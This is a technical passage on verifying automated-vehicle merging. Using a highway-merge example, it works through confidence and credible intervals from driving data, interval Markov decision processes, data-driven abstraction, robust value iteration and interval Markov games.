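In one successful case, the vehicle sped up to merge ahead of a truck, detected that the truck was not yielding, and merged behind it, as the human driver had done. According to Liu and colleagues, most failures occurred because the planner could not infer a driver's intention with enough confidence or because the traffic left no safe gap.

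The surrounding cars again replayed their recorded movements, so a car that had made room for the original driver also made room for the automated one. The 97.5% measures how well the planner interprets recorded traffic and fits into it, not how well it forces its way in. With one collision in 198 merges, the true collision rate could still be 2%.

### Wrong priors and missing driver types

Critics of Bayesian methods object that a posterior is only as good as its prior and its *model class*, the set of possibilities it considers. For the share of drivers who yield, more data gradually reduce the effect of a poor prior. Suppose a sceptical modeller starts from Beta(2, 8), which is equivalent to having seen two yields in ten earlier encounters. After 20 recorded encounters with 17 yields, the posterior mean is 63%, compared with 82% under the uniform prior. After all 200 encounters, the means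 are 82% and 85%, and a vehicle that decides by expected cost can go under either prior. But the probability that *y* is below 0.8 is still 23% under the sceptical prior, compared with 4% under the uniform prior, so going satisfies the chance constraint only under the uniform prior.

The belief about an individual driver depends much more on its prior, because each encounter starts afresh and provides only a few seconds of data. If the initial probability of a cooperative driver were 0.95, it would still be 0.73 after she failed to slow down, and the vehicle would go, whereas with an initial probability of 0.8 it waits. Recordings can supply this prior and also test it. Although nobody can observe a driver's type, the beliefs imply that 69% of drivers who do not slow down will yield later, and the modeller can count how many do.

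The update can also make the vehicle too certain. If the vehicle takes a second reading a tenth of a second after the first and treats the two as independent, its belief falls from 0.36 to 0.08, although the second reading adds almost no information.

Leaving a possibility out of the model is more serious than choosing a poor prior. The Beta posterior gives all drivers in this situation the same probability of yielding. For 40 drivers who have each closed the gap once, its 95% prediction range is roughly 29 to 38 yields, but only 22 of them yielded in the recordings. More recordings of mixed traffic would narrow the credible interval around 85%, and with it the predicted range for these drivers.

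Some mistakes in the model class do little harm. When Sunberg and Kochenderfer gave their planners a wrong assumption about how drivers' traits are correlated, performance declined only gradually, though the drivers still followed the rules built into the planners' models. To bound performance, Wang and colleagues assume that the variance of the belief is at least the average squared error in θ. That assumption fails when no value of θ can describe a driver's behaviour.

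The belief alone does not reveal such a driver, because the probabilities of the listed types always add up to 1. Suppose the approaching driver swerves, and the model gives this a probability of 0.2% for a cooperative driver and 0.1% for an uncooperative one. The belief that she is cooperative then rises from 0.8 to 0.89, which is high enough for the vehicle to go. The poor fit shows up in the denominator of Bayes' rule, which is the probability of the observation averaged over both types. It was 0.22 when she failed to slow down and is 0.0018 when she swerves. A planner can monitor this number and, when it becomes very small, stop relying on the belief and treat the driver as a worst-case opponent.

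## Turning driving data into intervals of probability

The Beta posterior for the merge depends on the modeller's choice of prior. An interval model needs no prior, because engineers can calculate the limits of each interval from counts.

### From counts to one interval

Engineers first choose the chance of error they will accept for the whole model, often 5%, and divide it among the intervals. They then count how often each state s and joint action (a, b) occurs in the recordings, N(s, a, b), and how often each next state s′ follows, N(s, a, b, s′). The ratio N(s, a, b, s′) / N(s, a, b) estimates the transition probability P(s′ | s, a, b). A statistical formula calculates each interval from this estimate, the number of observations N(s, a, b) and its share of the permitted error.

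In the merge, such counts would give *q*, the probability that an aborted merge ends in a conflict. To replace the driver's free choice with a driver model, engineers also count how often drivers chose each action in each state, such as the 170 yields in 200 encounters.

*Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far the observed share ŷ is likely to be from the true share *y* after n independent observations:

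Pr(|ŷ − y| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

The factor of 2 covers errors in both directions. Setting the right-hand side equal to the permitted error δ and solving for ε gives the half-width of the interval:

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

With n = 200 and δ = 0.05, ε is √(3.69/400), or about 0.096, so the interval for *y* runs from 0.754 to 0.946. At the lower end, the probability of a conflict if the vehicle goes is 0.246 × 0.05 = 1.23%, so the vehicle has to wait. Because n is under a square root, halving the interval's width takes four times as many encounters.

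Hoeffding's formula gives the same width whether 50% or 85% of drivers yield, although shares near 0 or 1 vary less from sample to sample. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* takes account of this by using the exact probability of each possible count. For k yields in n encounters, its lower end is the value y_L that solves

Σ_{i=k}^{n} C(n, i) y_L^i (1 − y_L)^{n−i} = δ/2,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i encounters out of n. If the true share were y_L, a sample with 170 yields or more would turn up only 2.5% of the time. The upper end follows in the same way from samples with 170 yields or fewer. The interval runs from 0.793 to 0.896, and the bound on the conflict probability falls to 1.04%, just above the limit. If drivers kept yielding 85% of the time, the vehicle could go after about 260 encounters under Clopper–Pearson and after about 740 under Hoeffding.

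Only the lower end of the interval affects whether this vehicle may go. An engineer who bounds that end alone can allot the whole 5% error probability to it, which raises the Clopper–Pearson limit to 0.802 and lowers the conflict bound to 0.99%, so the vehicle may go on the same 200 encounters. With so little data, the choice of formula determines whether the vehicle may go, so engineers have to make that choice before they see the counts. They also have to fix the number of encounters in advance, because somebody who keeps recording until the lower limit passes 0.8 will eventually get a favourable sample by luck, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

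Estimating the probability of a rare event takes far more data. Even if all 30 drivers who held their speed had faced an aborted merge and none of these merges had ended in a conflict, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit for *q* would be 11.6%, more than twice the 5% that the example assumes, and Hoeffding's would be 25%. An interval of roughly 1% to 5% would require something like 10 conflicts in 400 aborted merges. The example treats the interval for *q* as certain, but in practice it would be the harder of the two to obtain.

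Both formulas assume independent observations. If an engineer counted ten video frames from each of the 200 encounters as separate observations, n would rise to 2,000 and the Hoeffding half-width would shrink to 0.03 without any new information about drivers. Treating ten encounters with the same driver as independent causes a milder version of this problem.

### Many intervals at once

If a model has 1,000 state-action pairs, each with its own 95% interval, as many as 50 of the intervals could be wrong on average, and a worst-case calculation relies on all of them being correct. The *union bound* is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. So if each interval is wrong with probability at most 0.05/1,000, all 1,000 are correct with probability at least 95%.

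With two possible outcomes and 200 observations per pair, the Hoeffding half-width becomes √(ln(40,000)/400), or about 0.163. The table shows the effect on a pair with 170 yields out of 200.

| | Interval for *y*, alone | Conflict bound | Interval for *y*, one of 1,000 | Conflict bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.754 to 0.946 | 1.23% | 0.687 to 1 | 1.56% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.793 to 0.896 | 1.04% | 0.726 to 0.934 | 1.37% |

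Under the union bound, the interval width grows slowly with the number of pairs, because the number of intervals enters through a logarithm. Even a million pairs would widen the Hoeffding half-width only to 0.209. Collecting 200 observations for every pair is the harder task. To bring the Hoeffding lower limit up to 0.8 for each of the 1,000 pairs, engineers would need about 2,120 encounters per pair, or more than two million in total. A pair that never occurs in the recordings gets an interval from 0 to 1.

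Engineers can divide the permitted error unevenly, because the union bound requires only that the shares add up to 5%. If they give 4% to the pair on which the merge depends and split the remaining 1% equally among the other 999, the half-width for the merge falls from 0.163 to 0.099, while the others grow only to 0.175. They have to choose this division in advance too.

Pooling data can also narrow the intervals. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker combine the counts of transitions that share the same unknown probability, a technique called *parameter tying*. If the 1,000 pairs fell into 100 groups of ten with equal probabilities, each group would have 2,000 observations and an interval half-width of 0.046. These narrower intervals depend on the assumption that drivers behave identically within each group, and the confidence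 level does not account for the chance that this assumption is wrong.

Pooling drivers can even rule out a manoeuvre that the data support. In the merge recordings, 148 of the 160 drivers who had not closed the gap yielded, as did 22 of the 40 who had closed it. With the 5% error probability divided equally between two Hoeffding intervals, the share of drivers who yield is between 0.808 and 1 in the first group and between 0.316 and 0.784 in the second. If the vehicle goes, the bound on the probability of conflict is 0.96% in front of a driver who has not closed the gap and 3.4% in front of one who has. The vehicle may therefore merge in front of drivers who have not closed the gap, who are the majority, whereas under the pooled interval it could not merge at all.

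### Confidence intervals and credible intervals

For the merge, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval (0.793 to 0.896) is nearly the same as the 95% credible interval from the Beta posterior, although "95%" means something different in each.

A confidence level describes the procedure used to compute an interval. If many teams each recorded 200 encounters on this ramp and computed an interval, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true share, whatever that share is. A worst-case guarantee requires this kind of statement because it holds without any assumption about which shares are plausible. But the confidence level does not give the probability that *y* lies in any one team's interval, so an engineer cannot use it to calculate an expected cost or the probability that *y* is below 0.8.

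A credible interval does provide such probabilities, given the data and the prior, but it does not guarantee how often the interval will contain a particular true share. If 85% of drivers really yield, the sceptical modeller who starts from Beta(2, 8) would, after 20 encounters, get a 95% credible interval that contains the true value in fewer than one sample in five. With 200 encounters the prior matters much less, but many cells of a large model will have only 20 encounters.

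A third kind of interval mixes the two ideas. It starts from a prior interval, weighted as a chosen number of imaginary observations, and updates both ends with the counts. With a prior interval from 0 to 1 and 10 imaginary observations, the merge data give 170/210 to 180/210, or 0.81 to 0.86. The vehicle could go, but the interval is not guaranteed to contain the true share at any stated rate. Schnitzer and colleagues use such intervals only to search for a good policy. They then certify the policy with guaranteed intervals computed from separate data, so a poor interval in the search can produce a poor policy but cannot make the certificate false.

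### The Berkeley driver study

The 2014 simulator study by Sadigh and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley was an early attempt to carry out every step from recorded driving to a verified probability. Several people drove four courses in CarSim, a commercial car simulator, and produced over an hour of training data. A phone application prompted them to answer calls and texts while driving, and a Kinect camera tracked their arms. The researchers recorded the steering angle every 30 milliseconds.

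They sorted the recordings into situations with *k-means clustering*, which groups similar data points around a chosen number of centres. They formed 50 clusters from the next four seconds of road, including its curvature, any obstacles and the car's offset from the lane centre. They then split each cluster into three according to the positions of the driver's wrists, elbows and shoulders over the past two seconds. This gave 150 clusters, each meant to represent one kind of situation and driver posture.

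For every cluster, they collected the steering over the next 1.2 seconds and fed it into a simplified model of a car travelling at about 60 miles per hour. This turned each recording into a short path that ended in the right lane, in the left lane or off the road. They used the shares of paths with each ending as the transition probabilities.

To represent a longer manoeuvre, the researchers linked clusters along a road with a straight, a right turn, a left turn and another straight. They built one version with an obstacle before the right turn and one without. The result is a *convex Markov chain*, whose transition probabilities can take any value in a convex set, such as an interval. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members.

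The researchers then used the PRISM model checker, a program that computes probabilities in such models, with an added algorithm for the uncertain transitions. They calculated the highest and lowest probabilities of four outcomes: leaving the road, finishing the course without swerving, finishing it entirely in the right lane, and finishing it without braking. They analyzed attentive and distracted driving separately and reported results for three drivers.

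In the models fitted to each of the three drivers, distraction and the obstacle each raised the probability of leaving the road, though the size of the distraction effect varied from person to person. The models also reflected individual habits. The second driver often ended up in the left lane while the other two mostly kept right, and the third rarely braked while the other two braked often. The study assumed that a driver remains attentive or distracted for the whole manoeuvre, and it left changes of attention during the manoeuvre to future work.

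The intervals in this study cannot support a guarantee of the kind described above, because the rule that produces them, [CL × p, (2 − CL) × p], ignores the number of observations. At a level of 95%, the merge data give 0.8075 to 0.8925 for yielding and 0.1425 to 0.1575 for holding. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, the second interval restricts yielding to between 0.8425 and 0.8575. The conflict bound would then be 0.79%, and the vehicle could go. Data with only 17 yields in 20 encounters would give the same figures, although the Clopper–Pearson interval would run from 0.62 to 0.97.

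The rule gives narrower intervals to rarer outcomes, so it is least cautious about the outcomes where caution matters most. An outcome that never occurred in the recordings gets the interval [0, 0], so the model treats it as impossible.

Sadigh and colleagues preferred a set based on *likelihood*, the probability of the recorded data under given transition probabilities. If h_i is the number of times outcome i occurred and f_i its unknown probability, the set contains every f that satisfies

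Σ_i h_i log f_i ≥ β.

The left-hand side reaches its maximum, β_max, at the observed shares, and a lower β admits probabilities that fit the data less well. If h contains counts, the set shrinks as data accumulate. For the merge, the usual 95% set puts *y* between 0.796 and 0.895, close to the Clopper–Pearson interval. The 95% set relies on a large-sample approximation, so it is less reliable for rare outcomes. With three or more outcomes, the likelihood set also improves on intervals by excluding combinations of probabilities that are implausible together. Intervals let nature push several probabilities to their limits at once.

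However, the formula that Sadigh and colleagues print for choosing β reverses the usual meaning of a confidence level. It sets CL to 1 − F(2(β_max − β)), where F is the cumulative distribution function of a chi-squared distribution, so a higher level gives a smaller set. The usual definition leaves out the "1 −". For the merge at 95%, with one degree of freedom per outcome as in the study, the printed formula gives an interval of only 0.842 to 0.858. The study's results follow the same pattern, with the computed probability of leaving the road falling as the level rose from 60% to 99%. The qualitative comparison of attentive and distracted driving still holds, but the study's 95% does not mean a 95% chance that the set contains the true probabilities.

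### From continuous motion to a finite model

Counting works for a driver who either yields or holds, but positions and speeds are continuous, so an exact position almost never recurs. Engineers therefore divide the space of positions and speeds into cells and treat each cell as a single state. This finite model is an *abstraction* of the continuous one. *Data-driven* methods build it from samples of the system's behaviour. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that the same action can take a random system from one cell to any of several others, so the finite model has to be an MDP, or an IMDP if it stores bounds instead of exact probabilities.

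The bounds are necessary even with unlimited data, because the probability of reaching a particular cell depends on where in the present cell the car started. Suppose the cells divide the gap between two cars into steps of five metres, and in one recording the gap shrinks by three metres in a second. A gap that started somewhere between 20 and 25 metres ends somewhere between 17 and 22. This range overlaps two cells and fits inside neither. In general, if R is the range of possible next states and C is a cell,

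Pr(R lies inside C) ≤ Pr(next state in C) ≤ Pr(R touches C).

Engineers can estimate both outer probabilities by counting recordings. They compute the lower end of the interval from the number of ranges that lie inside the cell, and the upper end from the number that touch it.

In this example a range five metres wide almost never fits inside a cell five metres wide, so every lower limit is zero. Control methods avoid this by letting the controller compensate for the starting position. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) defines an action as a move into a chosen target region. The action is available in a cell only if, without noise, the controller could reach the target from every point in the cell. The range of next states is then the target region, shifted by a noise sample and enlarged to allow for any unknown property of the vehicle.

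The method assumes linear dynamics and noise that is independent from step to step and always follows the same distribution. It needs only samples from that distribution, which can be unknown. The lower limits come from *scenario optimisation*, which uses random samples to bound the probability that a new sample breaks a constraint. The upper limits come from a one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality. If there are L cells and M actions, and each interval is wrong with probability at most 2β, then by the union bound the whole IMDP is correct with probability at least 1 − 2βLM.

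The guarantee must also hold for the real vehicle. At each step the controller finds the cell that contains the vehicle, looks up the IMDP policy's action for that cell and steers towards the corresponding target. If the intervals contain the real transition probabilities, the vehicle cannot do worse than the robust value, which is the worst case over those intervals. This also requires every cell that overlaps the unsafe region to count as unsafe. If a conflict means a gap under 15 metres and one cell covers gaps of 14 to 19 metres, the model must treat a gap of 18 metres as a conflict.

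Badings and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone whose mass lay somewhere between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. They used 480 cells and 20,000 noise samples, and the calculation took about three seconds. At the extreme masses, the drone met its computed probability of success from every starting state. With a controller designed for a mass of exactly 1 kg, with no allowance for error, it fell short of the computed probability from 6% of starting states.

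Cars have nonlinear dynamics. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to nonlinear motion and replaced scenario optimisation with Clopper–Pearson intervals, which were tighter in its tests. The method needs separate samples of the noise and of the motion without noise. A simulator can provide both, but nobody can record how a car on a road would have moved without disturbances.

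*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) presents another method, which needs only recordings of a state, an input and the noisy state that followed, plus a known upper bound on the system's *Lipschitz constant*. If the constant is L, two starting states a distance d apart lead to next states at most L × d apart under the same input and the same noise. One recorded transition therefore shows roughly where the system would have gone from every other point in the cell. Dividing each cell into smaller *voxels* reduces d and lets the controller choose a different input in each part of the cell.

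They tested this on a simulated car that had to reach a parking space in a small maze. The model's two state variables were the car's coordinates, and the state space was divided into 144 cells of nine voxels each. The abstraction had 8,199 transitions, and allowing each an error of 0.05/10,000 kept the total error below 5%. Building it took 200 million samples and 72 minutes. Without voxels, the guarantee was empty.

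Modelling a merge takes more variables. With a position and a speed for each of two cars, and 12 divisions per variable, there would be 20,736 cells instead of 144. Keeping the same number of samples per cell would require about 29 billion samples. Nazeri and colleagues acknowledge that their earlier method works only for systems with few state variables. One way to reduce these numbers is to model part of a system and treat the influence of the rest as a bounded disturbance. Badings and colleagues did this for the heating of a five-room building. They modelled each room separately and allowed for any heat flow that its neighbours could cause at their permitted temperatures. Doing the same for traffic would mean assuming that surrounding cars do the worst their bounds allow, which would bring back some of the caution of worst-case planning.

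These methods face a more basic obstacle when applied to a human driver. The controller can correct for its own vehicle's position within a cell, but it cannot steer the other car towards a convenient target, so the lower probability limits for that car may remain zero. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also traces zeros at the ends of intervals to the margin that a Lipschitz constant adds, and human decisions may have no Lipschitz constant. For example, if a driver brakes for gaps under 20 metres and otherwise holds her speed, two almost identical situations can lead to clearly different next states.

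Engineers can avoid part of this difficulty by separating her decision from the car's motion. They treat yielding and holding as discrete actions, estimate their probabilities by counting, and use an abstraction only for how the cars move once both sides have acted. But counting estimates the average probability over a cell, while the guarantee has to hold at every point in it. If the probability of yielding changes by at most one percentage point per metre of gap and the cell is five metres wide, the lower limit of 0.754 has to drop by another 0.05, to 0.704. Engineers have to justify the limit of one percentage point per metre separately.

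*DARSY* (2026) presents a software tool for data-driven abstraction and describes the same two families of assumptions. In one, only the noise distribution is unknown. In the other, the dynamics are unknown but a Lipschitz constant is available. The paper reports that no earlier general-purpose tool was known, so anyone who wanted to apply these methods to a new system had to write much of the software themselves.

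### Guarantees across drivers and roads

All these intervals describe a single environment, such as one ramp with one population of drivers, but an automated vehicle will also use ramps that nobody recorded. Schnitzer and colleagues provide a guarantee for this case that holds if the recorded environments are a random sample of those the vehicle will meet.

Each environment is an MDP with its own unknown transition probabilities. The researchers use recorded trajectories to learn an IMDP for each sampled environment, then compute the policy's robust value in each IMDP. The lowest of these values is the performance guarantee, which holds in a new environment except with probability ε, the *risk bound*.

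If the performance in each of N sampled environments is known exactly, the probability that more than a share ε of all environments are worse than the worst sampled one is at most (1 − ε)^N. For N = 300 and a confidence of 99%, solving (1 − ε)^300 = 0.01 gives ε ≈ 1.5%. In practice the performances come from IMDPs, each of which may be wrong. With an error probability of 0.0001 per IMDP, the probability that all 300 are correct is only about 97%, too low for an overall confidence of 99%. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore allow a few IMDPs to be wrong and accept a larger ε.

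Their experiments used 600 sampled environments for most benchmarks, half to train the policy and half to verify it, with up to a million trajectories in each environment. For a drone that flies around obstacles in changing wind, the policy's guaranteed probability of success was 0.710, and its true worst value in the sampled environments was 0.711. The bound on the risk of falling below the guarantee in a new environment was 2.7%. The policy did so in 0.3% of 1,000 new environments, so the bound was valid but cautious. Ignoring the ten worst sampled environments generally improves the guaranteed performance but raises the risk bound to 7.5%. None of the benchmarks involves road traffic. The "semi-autonomous vehicle" is an explorer that crosses a grid while keeping in touch with its controller over unreliable radio channels.

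In driving, an environment could be an individual driver. The guarantee would then be that, with 99% confidence, at most 2.7% of drivers have a conflict probability above the guaranteed level. This is much stronger than a bound on the average driver. The recorded yielding rate of 85% could mean that every driver yields 85% of the time, or that 85% of drivers always yield and the rest never do. The average conflict probability is 0.75% in both cases. In the second case, 15% of drivers have a conflict probability of 5%, so a vehicle that always goes would meet a 1% limit for only 85% of drivers, not the required 97.3%.

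Ordinary recordings cannot support the stronger statement, because they rarely show the same driver twice. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating one driver's probability of yielding to within five percentage points, with an error probability of 0.0001, takes almost 2,000 encounters with that driver. Ramps are more practical as the environment, since thousands of drivers pass each one. With 300 randomly chosen ramps, the statement would be that at most 2.7% of ramps have a conflict probability above 1%. If the conflict probability can never exceed 5%, the average over all ramps is then at most 0.027 × 0.05 + 0.973 × 0.01, or about 1.1%. If engineers recorded only ramps that already had traffic cameras, the sample would not be random, and neither figure would apply to ramps without cameras.

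## Computing the worst-case probability of a conflict

Once every transition has a probability interval, engineers can compute the highest conflict probability that the intervals allow. The calculation works backwards from the end of the encounter, and at each step it uses the probabilities within the intervals that make a conflict most likely.

### One vehicle and an interval model of the driver

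Let V_k(s) be the worst-case probability of a conflict within k steps of state s. It is 1 in the conflict state and 0 in any state where the encounter has ended safely. In all other states V_0 is 0, because no time remains for a conflict. If the vehicle takes action a with k steps left, the worst-case probability is

Q_k(s, a) = max_{p ∈ 𝒫(s, a)} Σ_{s′} p(s′) V_{k−1}(s′).

Here 𝒫(s, a) contains every list of next-state probabilities that respects the intervals and adds up to 1. The safest policy takes the action with the smallest Q:

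V_k(s) = min_a Q_k(s, a).

This is the *robust Bellman equation*, and applying it for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on is *robust value iteration*. In the merge, the safest policy is to always wait, which has a conflict probability of zero. To check whether the vehicle may go, engineers fix a policy and use its action in the equation instead of taking the minimum over actions.

For intervals, a *greedy* rule solves the maximisation over p. Suppose the driver can respond to a merging vehicle in three ways, with these invented numbers:

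| Driver's response | Interval | Conflict probability after it | Nature's choice | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yields | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Holds her speed | 0.08 to 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.011 |
| Accelerates | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.024 |

Nature first gives every response its lower limit, which uses 0.79 of the probability and leaves 0.21 to distribute. It then raises the most dangerous response, accelerating, to its upper limit, which takes 0.07. The remaining 0.14 goes to holding, the next most dangerous response, and brings it to 0.22. Yielding stays at its lower limit, so the worst-case conflict probability is 0.011 + 0.024 = 0.035.

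No other choice is worse, because any other permitted set of probabilities could be made more harmful by moving some probability from a safer response to a more dangerous one. Using the upper limits for both dangerous responses would give 3.65%, but even with yielding at its lower limit, the probabilities would add up to 1.03 rather than 1.

The calculation also indicates that more data on how often drivers accelerate would help most. Accelerating accounts for more than two thirds of the risk, although at most 8% of drivers do it. If further recordings lowered the upper limit for accelerating from 0.08 to 0.02, the worst-case probability of a conflict would fall to 1.85%. Raising the lower limit for yielding from 0.70 to 0.75 would reduce that probability only to 3.25%.

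The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives this algorithm for problems in which high values are good, such as the probability of success. The algorithm therefore assigns as much probability as possible to the states with the lowest values first. For a conflict probability, high values are bad, so the order has to be reversed. Keeping the original order would give the best case, 0.75%, instead of the worst case, 3.5%.

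In longer encounters, the danger of each next state must also be calculated. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (2013) points out that finding the worst-case probabilities requires only the ranking of the states by value. Its method ranks the states by their current estimates, picks the worst probabilities for that ranking, updates the estimates and repeats. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the same property to prove an efficiency result for a related method, robust policy iteration, with a fixed discount factor. A discount factor below 1 gives later events less weight, but conflict probabilities count late conflicts in full, so the result does not apply to them directly.

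In the merge example, nature picks 0.754 for the probability that the driver yields, the lower end of the Hoeffding interval, and 0.05 for *q*, the probability that an aborted merge ends in a conflict. The worst-case probability of a conflict if the vehicle goes is therefore (1 − 0.754) × 0.05, the same 1.23% as before.

### When to stop the calculation

The conflict bound for a fixed horizon of k steps is exact after k iterations. Without a fixed horizon, the calculation approaches the answer gradually, so the result depends on when it stops.

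Suppose the vehicle tries again with the next car whenever it aborts without a conflict. The worst-case probability that a series of up to n attempts includes a conflict is then

V_n = 0.246 × (0.05 + 0.95 × V_{n−1}).

Starting from V_0 = 0, this gives 1.23%, 1.52% and 1.58%, rising towards a limit of 1.61%. A program that stops early therefore underestimates the risk. He and Parker stop when the values barely change between rounds, and they acknowledge that this does not guarantee any particular accuracy.

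Engineers can err on the safe side by computing the probability of success instead, which in this example is the probability that the vehicle eventually merges safely. The guaranteed probability of success also rises from below. Subtracting it from 1 gives a conflict bound that falls from above, through 24.6%, 7.0% and 2.9%, eventually to 1.61%, so stopping early overstates the risk.

*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* adds an upper estimate of the success probability, so that the program can stop when the two estimates meet. In some models the upper estimate would stay at 1 and the two would never meet, so the paper multiplies it by a factor slightly below 1 in every round. This makes the calculation end, and the lower estimate it returns never exceeds the true guaranteed probability. The paper's second algorithm is exact. It fixes nature's probabilities,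 solves the resulting ordinary MDP, updates nature's probabilities in response to the solution, and repeats until nothing improves. On a model with 1,600 states, it converged after about five rounds.

### Ties and tools

A worst-case calculation can rate two options as equal when one is clearly better. Suppose the probability of a conflict is exactly 1% if the vehicle merges in front of one car, and between 0.2% and 1% if it merges in front of another. The worst case is 1% for both. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) breaks such ties with a second calculation. Among the policies with the best worst case, it selects one that does best under the most favourable probabilities. In tests on grid worlds, the second calculation less than doubled the running time.

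Those tests used PRISM, the model checker used in the Berkeley driver study, which now handles IMDPs directly. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) presents a software package dedicated to robust value iteration, with policies and adversaries that can either maximise or minimise a probability. For a conflict bound, the policy has to minimise the probability of a conflict while the adversary maximises it.

### Games with interval probabilities

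The figure of 1.23% relies on an interval for how often drivers yield. If the driver can do anything, the worst case is that she holds every time. Going then has a worst-case value of 0.05, and the recordings limit only *q*.

This version of the merge is an *interval Markov game*. He and Parker write the robust Bellman equation for such games from the side of a player who maximises. For a vehicle that minimises the probability of a conflict, it becomes

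V(s) = min_σ max_τ Σ_{a,b} σ(a) τ(b) Z(a, b),

with Z(a, b) = max_{p ∈ 𝒫(s, a, b)} Σ_{s′} p(s′) V(s′).

Here σ and τ are the probabilities with which the vehicle and the driver choose their actions. The greedy rule computes Z for each pair of actions, which leaves an ordinary game with one table of numbers.

In an IMDP, the vehicle never needs to choose at random to secure the best worst case. In a game, randomising can help. Suppose the ramp is ending and the vehicle must merge either ahead of the driver or behind her, while she either speeds up or slows down. The conflict probabilities are:

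| | Driver speeds up | Driver slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle merges ahead | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0 |
| Vehicle merges behind | 0 | 0.01 to 0.03 |

Nature raises the two intervals to 0.05 and 0.03. If the vehicle merges ahead with probability x, the lowest risk v that it can secure is the solution of a *linear programme*, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints:

minimise v, subject to 0.05x ≤ v, 0.03(1 − x) ≤ v and 0 ≤ x ≤ 1.

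Each driver action gives one constraint. The solution is x = 0.375, with a conflict probability of about 1.9% whatever the driver does. A vehicle that always merged behind her would have a worst-case probability of 3%.

This advantage depends on both sides choosing at the same moment. If the driver sees where the vehicle is heading before she responds, randomising no longer helps, and the lowest achievable worst-case probability of a conflict is 3%. Engineers therefore have to check that she does not react to the vehicle's move within the same one-second step before they rely on a random policy.

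### Nature as an added player

To prove that this method is correct, He and Parker turn the interval game into an ordinary Markov game with nature as an added player. After the vehicle and the driver have chosen a and b in state s, play moves to an extra state (s, a, b), in which only nature acts. Nature picks the probabilities from which the next state is drawn. A worst-case driver and nature both try to make a conflict as likely as possible, so they can be treated as a single opponent, and the standard theory of two-player games applies.

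Nature has infinitely many lists to choose from, but one of the worst always lies at a corner of the permitted set, where at most one probability is strictly between its limits, like the 0.22 for holding in the earlier example. There can still be many corners, about 3.9 million for 21 possible next states that each have a probability between 1/42 and 3/42. The greedy rule finds a worst list by sorting the states, so the program never has to build the enlarged game.

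He and Parker prove that when the driver is a worst-case opponent, the value is the same whether nature commits to its probabilities before the others choose or afterwards, even though a player who moves later often has an advantage. In the ramp example, when the vehicle merges ahead of a driver who speeds up, the most harmful probability is 0.05 however often this combination occurs, so nature gains nothing by waiting to see the players' actions. The general proof also uses the fact that a finite game between two opposed players has a single value, whichever side reveals its policy first. The result saves time because a program can solve nature's problem once for each pair of actions instead of once for each pair of policies.

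### Running times

He and Parker built their method into PRISM-games, a model checker for Markov games. They took existing benchmark games, widened every uncertain transition probability slightly in both directions (by 0.01 in most games), and ran the calculations on an Apple M1 computer with 16 GB of memory. The table compares the running times with those for exactly known probabilities. Some games have two opposed sides, and in the others each side pursues its own aim.

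| Game | Sides | States | Exact probabilities | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot coordination | Opposed | 20,450 | 16 s | 32 s |
| User-centric network | Opposed | 104,897 | 3,526 s | 3,729 s |
| Aloha (radio protocol) | Opposed | 2,237,981 | 4,670 s | 4,261 s |
| Medium access | Own aims | 10,591 | 578 s | 614 s |
| Robot coordination | Own aims | 20,450 | 9 s | 2,896 s |
| Aloha with a deadline | Own aims | 413,035 | 4 s | 3,306 s |

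When the two sides had opposed aims, using intervals at most roughly doubled the running time. The largest Aloha game finished sooner with intervals because the values converged in fewer iterations. When the sides had separate aims, intervals made some games hundreds of times slower.

None of the benchmarks models road traffic. A traffic game with three vehicles and 100 states per vehicle has a million joint states, fewer than the largest Aloha game. But players in the Aloha game rarely have more than one action available, and He and Parker found that running time appears to depend more on the number of actions than on the number of states. A traffic game of similar size, in which each vehicle can choose among four accelerations in every state, would probably take much longer.

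Small uncertainties add up over several steps. In one version of the robot game, a robot has to reach its goal by a deadline without a collision. On a small grid with a deadline of four steps, replacing exact transition probabilities with intervals lowered the guaranteed probability of success from 0.81 to 0.77. On a larger grid with a deadline of twelve steps, the guaranteed probability fell from 0.52 to 0.42, although no transition probability could change by more than 0.01.

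Some of the reported costs change in the wrong direction. A hostile nature should raise a cost that a player is trying to minimise, but in the largest robot game in the table with opposed sides, the cost fell from 13.15 with exact probabilities to 12.84 with intervals. The exact probabilities lie inside the intervals, so the true worst case cannot be below 13.15. The figures would make sense if nature had lowered the cost, as it would against a player who maximises it. Anyone who uses the tool to minimise a conflict probability should first test it on a small example with a known answer. Maximising the probability of ending the encounter without a conflict avoids the problem, since the reported probabilities of success fall when intervals are used, as they should.

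### Robust equilibria

A real driver has her own goals and does not usually want a conflict. If each player pursues a separate aim, the corresponding solution is a *robust Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies that remains a Nash equilibrium for any transition probabilities within the intervals.

Such a pair may not exist. Suppose the vehicle's lane is ending, so it always goes. Yielding has a cost of 2 for the driver. Holding has no cost unless the aborted merge ends in a conflict, which has a cost of 100. Since *q* lies between 0.01 and 0.05, the expected cost of holding is between 1 and 5. Holding is better if *q* is below 0.02 and yielding is better if it is above, so no single response is best for every possible value of *q*. Choosing at random does not help, because one of the two actions is strictly better whenever *q* differs from 0.02.

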